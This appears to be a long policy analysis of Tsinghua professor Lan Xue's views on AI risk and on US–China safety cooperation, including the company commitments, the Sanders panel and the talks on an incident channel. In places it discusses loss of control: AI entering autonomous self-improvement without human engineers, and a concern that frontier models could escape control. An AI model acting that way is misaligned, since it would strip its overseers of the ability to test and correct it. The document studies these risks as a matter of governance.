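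The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris uses ideas from IDAIS. It calls for scientific consensus on "risks and red lines", a phrase that also appears in the Venice statement. The English text includes "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, but the Chinese text calls only in general terms for early warning about such systems and does not mention thresholds. The borrowing is also less significant than it looks, because Xue, Yao and Zeng had been involved in both IDAIS and CnAISDA, and it shows little about what officials thought.

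Singer and colleagues suggest two reasons why the government may have backed the association. The first is that Chinese leaders had begun to worry about catastrophic risk. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. The second is that China wanted to take part in the meetings that other countries' institutes were holding. The Carnegie researchers think the second was probably the main motive, though they credit Xue and his colleagues with genuine concern.

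They suggested the World AI Conference that July as an early test of whether senior leaders would engage with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments would follow. CnAISDA ran the conference's first plenary session on safety, and Xue was among the speakers. At the session, Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the state planning agency, said institutions had founded CnAISDA "with the support of the government". This was the first time an official had publicly confirmed that support. Premier Li said that humans should always control AI, but Concordia AI found little in the official summary that he had not said the year before.

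### The companies' commitments

The plenary's most concrete result was a new version of the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, had signed in December 2024. For those commitments, an industry alliance guided by the industry ministry had drawn on promises that AI developers made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to set risk thresholds that would trigger safety measures. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the time.

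The first five Chinese commitments, which cover safety teams, testing, data security, infrastructure security and openness about models, did not change in 2025. In the sixth, companies had promised to advance research on frontier safety. They now promised to prevent risks "in frontier fields" and to assess misuse more thoroughly, but the new text no longer mentions AI agents or robots and does not define the frontier risks. A new seventh commitment was to take part in international dialogue on safety. Five more companies signed, including the equipment maker ZTE and the phone maker Vivo.

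CAICT also published summaries of 43 ways companies carry out the commitments, but Concordia AI judged them too generic to show what any one company does. The Venice signatories had asked for outsiders to be able to check whether a model was safe enough to release, which the summaries do not allow. The clearest addition to the commitments was a promise to join international discussions, and no Chinese developer took on a duty to stop at a particular level of danger. On this evidence, the wish for a place in those discussions explains the commitments better than fear of catastrophe does. Xue later cited the commitments to Sanders, but nothing ties him to their drafting.

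### A shared research agenda and a proposed ban

Participants in international dialogues have found it easier to agree on what scientists should study than on what developers must not do. In April 2025 Singapore's government brought together researchers from 11 countries, including the United States and China, and from companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers' page *Lan XUE* (SCAI, 2025) lists Xue as a participant. The meeting's Singapore Consensus sets out research priorities for assessing the risks of AI systems, building trustworthy ones, and controlling them once they are in use. Control includes monitoring, off switches and ways to make society more resilient when safeguards fail.

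Xue called the document "a promising sign that the global community is coming together" (Davies, *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*, 2025). A highlighted quotation on the same page, about rival governments not wanting "nuclear blow-ups", is mistakenly credited to Xue, but the article's text attributes it to Max Tegmark of MIT. Tegmark also said competitors could agree in Singapore because companies can discuss safety without giving away their "secret sauce". After a second meeting in May 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) updated the agenda to reflect the spread of autonomous agents and the growth of misuse.

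The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025, made a far more contentious demand. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The institute soon reported almost 65,000 signatures, including those of the scientists Bengio, Hinton and Russell.

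Yao and Zhang signed the superintelligence statement, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* (2025). Whether Xue did is unconfirmed, and with so many signatories, his absence from news reports does not settle the matter. Signing would have committed him to more than the texts he is known to have signed. In Beijing he endorsed a ban on systems with particular dangerous abilities, and in *Science* he and his co-authors wanted governments to be able to halt development when they see such abilities emerge. Both proposals would let a company keep building more capable AI until its systems come close to having those abilities, whereas the superintelligence statement would make it wait until scientists and the public agree.

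## Views on AI risk and international cooperation in 2026

On 29 April 2026, Xue joined a public panel on Capitol Hill by video from China. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, convened it to discuss AI as an existential threat and how countries could respond together. The other speakers were Zeng Yi, also in China, Max Tegmark, and David Krueger of the University of Montreal.

Sanders asked Zeng about human extinction, and asked Xue whether countries had come together against the threat from AI as they had against nuclear war and pandemics. Xue replied that their efforts so far were "not enough and not very effective", according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. He listed the AI summits, the UN's scientific panel and planned dialogue, and various regional and bilateral initiatives, and called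 them fragmented.

He gave three reasons. The risks are so uncertain that people may not foresee all of them. Technology changes much faster than governance, which he called the "pacing problem". And geopolitics makes it very hard for the major AI countries to design guardrails together. Regulators would face the first two problems even if countries were on good terms, so geopolitics is the obstacle that talks between governments could do most to remove, and most of Xue's proposals that evening dealt with it.

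Xue wanted to start by dropping the "inaccurate narrative" that the United States and China are in an AI race. He argued that many leading companies are American or Chinese today, but a disruptive innovation could put firms from other countries ahead. He said the real race is a global one to build models that are safe, reliable and useful. The point that the leaders may change is a weak argument against the narrative, because two countries can race each other today even if a third wins later.

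Xue accepted that the United States and China are rivals, and asked both governments to find "safe zones" within that rivalry where their interests overlap. He thought safety was one, because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". He suggested that American and Chinese scientists could develop safety standards, technology and protocols together. I-AIIG's edited transcript leaves out the phrase "safe zones" but specifies that the protocols would be "protocols for emergencies". Xue also suggested that the two countries help others build their own AI capacity, because he thought it would be frightening if a few countries and companies held all the powerful tools.

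### The reaction in Washington

Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* pointed out that Sanders was breaking with both parties, which treat AI as a race against China. The Washington Post answered with an editorial headlined "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous", which described Xue and Zeng as having "made the case for involving the United Nations to create guardrails". That is a poor summary of Xue's part, because in the transcript he mentions the UN only in his list of efforts that fall short and directs his proposals at the United States and China.

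Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on social media that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. This conflicted with Xue's view that the United States and China should develop standards together. Within five months, however, Bessent was discussing AI with Chinese officials.

Conservative media focused on who the guests were. Fox News wrote of Sanders "cozying up to Chinese AI governance officials", although Xue is a professor who advises the government. Stoll attacked Tsinghua's ties to the Chinese state and military in the Daily Wire article *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, and linked the university to cyber-espionage. She also quoted Joe Lonsdale, co-founder of the defence company Palantir, who said China was "desperate to use the left" to hold America back.

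Stoll wrote before the panel met, so she was not responding to Xue's remarks there. Xue did not ask the United States to slow down in any of his answers. But his position is a good reason to read his account of Chinese regulation with care. He told Sanders that the regulation has weaknesses, and when the senator asked about children, he said that internet rules keep information safe for them and for society. He did not mention that the same system of rules censors political speech.

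### Loss of control and the question of a pause

At the end of July, the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, published an interview with Xue about the dangers of AI, which Pekingnology (2026) translated. He divided them into three types: malicious use or misuse; loss of control, which he called "the most concerning one"; and systemic risk, meaning AI's effects on different parts of society. In his view, misuse and loss of control have already begun to appear, while systemic effects are only starting because society has not yet adopted AI on a really large scale.

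Xue did not say directly why loss of control worries him most. He came closest at the end of the interview, when he described AI entering a cycle of continuous self-improvement without human engineers, which he said was "a stage that must be avoided". Nobody could then know how capable it might become. While engineers carry out each round of development, they can at least test the result before starting the next, but a system that designed its own successors could remove that opportunity.

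He did not say who should prevent it, or how. He had already signed an IDAIS statement in Beijing in 2024 that proposed a ban on autonomous self-improvement.

Xue told the newspaper that he believes humanity must keep ultimate control over AI systems and never delegate value judgements to them. He also suggested that humans and AI may become partners, with neither the master of the other, and acknowledged that this point would be contentious. The two ideas are in tension, because partners do not usually have ultimate control over each other. Xue did not define "ultimate control". It could mean an off switch, human approval of important decisions, or a limit on what developers may build, and these would place very different burdens on a company.

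Xue reported other people's views on pausing AI development without endorsing them. He said a growing number of people in the industry were asking whether it was time to "hit the pause button". When the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, he talked about self-improvement instead. In October he wrote that Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, feared that frontier models could escape control and had called on companies to "pause". He again presented this as a sign of rising concern.

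In his first answer at the Sanders panel, however, Zeng described the superintelligence statement as coming from "Max, Professor Lan Xue, and me, all together", and took it to mean that "we should stop superintelligence". This is the best evidence that Xue supported the statement, though Zeng was speaking loosely and Xue neither confirmed nor corrected this description in his own answers. Even if Xue supported the statement, a ban on superintelligence until certain conditions are met is different from a pause in work on today's models.

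### The lesson of the car

Xue takes the slow spread of AI through society as seriously as its dangers. In a speech that a Tsinghua institute published on 30 July, he argued against technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own path and society has to adapt. People who hold this belief tend to assume that better models will bring economic growth more or less automatically.

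He gave the car as a counterexample. For a decade or two after Karl Benz built his prototype, cars were amusements for the rich, and most people still used horses. Between about 1910 and 1945 Ford cut the price of the Model T from $850 to $300, but lower prices were only part of the change. Governments built new roads because the old ones suited carriages. Longer journeys required petrol stations, and families who could not pay at once needed loans and insurance. Licences, traffic lights and traffic laws let large numbers of people drive without constant accidents. After the Second World War the car reshaped society, as American families moved to suburbs and countries without oil came to depend on those that had it.

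Xue compared today's language models to early car engines. The models need chips, data centres and electricity, which governments are already paying for. They also need audits, certificates, and rules on who owns data and who is liable when a system fails. Companies have to redesign their work around AI, because adding it to existing routines achieves little.

He supported this by claiming that, outside a few sectors, AI had brought "much anticipation but little tangible progress". His evidence is thin and partly old. He cited unnamed consulting firms on disappointing returns and reports from several years ago that AI could read medical images better than doctors. He also cited a conversation a few years ago with California regulators, who told him that self-driving trucks were technically ready for motorways but that drivers' unions would delay them.

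More recent evidence suggests a wider effect, at least in research. In *中美AI合作有何新空间*, a commentary for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Zhang (2026) lists climate forecasting, new materials, protein research and mathematical proof among the fields where scientists already use AI. Xue wrote in October that frontier models such as Anthropic's Mythos could find large-scale security flaws on their own. His earlier remark is easier to defend as a description of ordinary companies' returns than of what AI can now do, and he did allow for exceptions.

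The comparison with cars also fits AI's benefits better than its dangers. A hospital cannot make much use of a diagnostic system until someone has settled who is liable for its mistakes, but a hacker can use a model as soon as it is available. Xue's three classes are consistent with this, since he thinks misuse and loss of control have arrived before wide adoption. Traffic laws followed years of accidents that each harmed a limited number of people, but regulators could not safely learn about loss of control in the same way.

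### The October article

Xue made his fullest statement of 2026 on international cooperation in *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* ("The state of global AI governance and its opportunities"), an article that a Shandong state broadcaster's news service published on 8 October. In it, he identified four structural problems.

- Governance is fragmented and its rules are weak. The UN has legitimacy but little capacity to act, the AI summits set agendas but bind nobody, and industry self-regulation lacks public accountability. Nothing between them has both legitimacy and the power to carry out decisions.
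- The major powers are moving apart. Technologically leading states deregulate at home while they use export controls and exclusive alliances abroad. The European Union, under competitive pressure, agreed to delay its duties for high-risk systems until the end of 2027.
- The gap between rich and poor countries is growing. A few states and companies hold most of the computing power, data and talent, and they train their models mainly on English and a few other languages.
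- Safety work lags behind the risks. National safety institutes have split into blocs, each with its own tests, and controls on technology and exchanges have disrupted joint research.

Xue had already raised fragmentation, geopolitics and the pacing problem in his answer to Sanders. He later explained why shared principles do so little for safety. Governments may agree that a model should be safe, but if each tests it differently and none accepts another's results, they cannot tell whether it meets the principle. Xue called this shortage of shared tools a matter of survival, given what models like Mythos could do.

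His remedy was mutual recognition of safety tests, under which countries would agree on methods and then accept one another's findings. He wanted to begin in the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the intergovernmental body initiated by China and founded in Shanghai in July. It had 29 founding members, and eight more countries had joined by the time he wrote. In the People's Daily interview, he had rejected the idea that WAICO would replace the UN, saying it would help turn agreed ideas into action.

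Xue considered test recognition the area with the widest agreement and manageable political sensitivity. That may be true of labels on AI-made content or privacy checks, which Zhang also suggests as a starting point, but it is less convincing for the most dangerous abilities. A government that accepts a foreign test of whether a model can help build a weapon has to trust the testers, who may have to reveal what they know about weapons. Membership is also a difficulty, because most of the founding members are from the Global South, and Xue had told People's Daily that perhaps only China and the United States could develop the largest models. Without the United States, WAICO would leave out many of the most important models.

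Xue expected a channel for reporting the risks of frontier models to be a priority in the first round of government talks between the United States and China. He thought such a channel was technical enough to build basic trust before the two sides turned to harder subjects.

Finally, he proposed a division of labour in which the UN would concentrate on building capacity, standards bodies and research institutes would handle testing, and the major powers would negotiate the most sensitive issues among themselves. This would need what he called "interface rules" to settle how the UN would recognise a test developed by the International Organization for Standardization, and how a deal between Washington and Beijing would become a rule for everyone else. Xue did not supply these rules, but he warned that without them the layers would only make the fragmentation worse.

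### What governments had taken up by December

The channel for reporting AI incidents has progressed furthest. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May to start talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). American and Chinese teams discussed AI in September, around a meeting in New York between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) reported on 21 September that the teams had proposed a notification system there for AI incidents that threaten national security. The two governments confirmed the channel after that month's Washington summit, which CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described as producing no major breakthroughs.

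Xue's article appeared almost two weeks later, but he probably wrote it before the summit, since he refers to an upcoming meeting between the presidents and does not mention the deal. The idea was already public or about to be, so the article cannot show that negotiators got it from him.

In early October, Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account affiliated with Chinese state television, listed what the two sides would have to settle for the channel to work: which incidents count, how quickly each side must report them, what it must share, and what happens if it fails to comply. In mid-November, public statements still did not reveal who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

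The governments had promised another round of talks in November. On 24 November, the page carrying Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion piece in Caixin, still described the round as due that month. It is unclear whether the talks took place.

Mutual recognition of tests has progressed much less. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that, before the presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models. Sharing methods could be a first step, but a government can learn how another tests models without accepting its results. On 1 November, Zhang wrote about recognition as a future possibility.

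Human control, which Xue wanted as the basic principle of safety cooperation, has received high-level support in one narrow area. Bessent said after Shenzhen that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that a week later neither side had explained how this would work. The agreement would not restrain a company training a civilian model.

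WAICO has political backing. At a Tsinghua meeting on 13 October, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang welcomed support for it from foreign business leaders. But Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026) does not mention safety tests or the working groups on weapons, infrastructure and loss of control that Xue wanted WAICO to set up first.

The prospects for interface rules look worst. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules for AI while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Agreements between Washington and Beijing can hardly become multilateral rules if one of the two governments rejects such rules in principle.

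### American and Chinese audiences

Xue told the Sanders panel that geopolitics kept the major AI countries apart, without blaming either side. In October, however, he blamed the technologically leading states, writing that they treat victory in AI as a way to preserve their dominance and use the language of governance to disguise a "technology blockade". He did not name the United States in that passage, but he almost certainly meant it, given the policies he listed.

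The restrictions are real. In November, the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent. The charge of disguise is weaker, because Bessent said openly that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Xue recommended that WAICO's training programmes build on the worldwide popularity of Chinese open models, and he valued aid to poorer countries partly because it would strengthen support for China's proposals. He thought American offers of technology would make recipients dependent, while Chinese offers would empower them.

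Xue also praised Xi's July proposals on openness, risk awareness, inclusiveness and solidarity, writing that they formed a complete framework of "major strategic significance". In People's Daily he admired the president's "vision and foresight" and saw little reason to expect more from the United States. Such praise is normal in Chinese state media and is poor evidence of what Xue privately thinks of the proposals. It does show that he presents his own ideas, such as test recognition, as ways of carrying out Xi's programme, which is probably how an adviser in his position gets his ideas considered.

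Xue also describes the AI race differently in China. He told an American audience that companies from other countries might overtake today's leaders, but at home in October he described China and the United States as the only two countries with a full range of AI technology.

His practical advice changed much less. In both settings he treated safety as the subject rivals can work together on, wanted scientists to keep cooperating on technical standards, and asked the leading countries to help the rest catch up. He also told both audiences that existing international bodies were not doing enough, and he explained why in more detail in the Chinese article.
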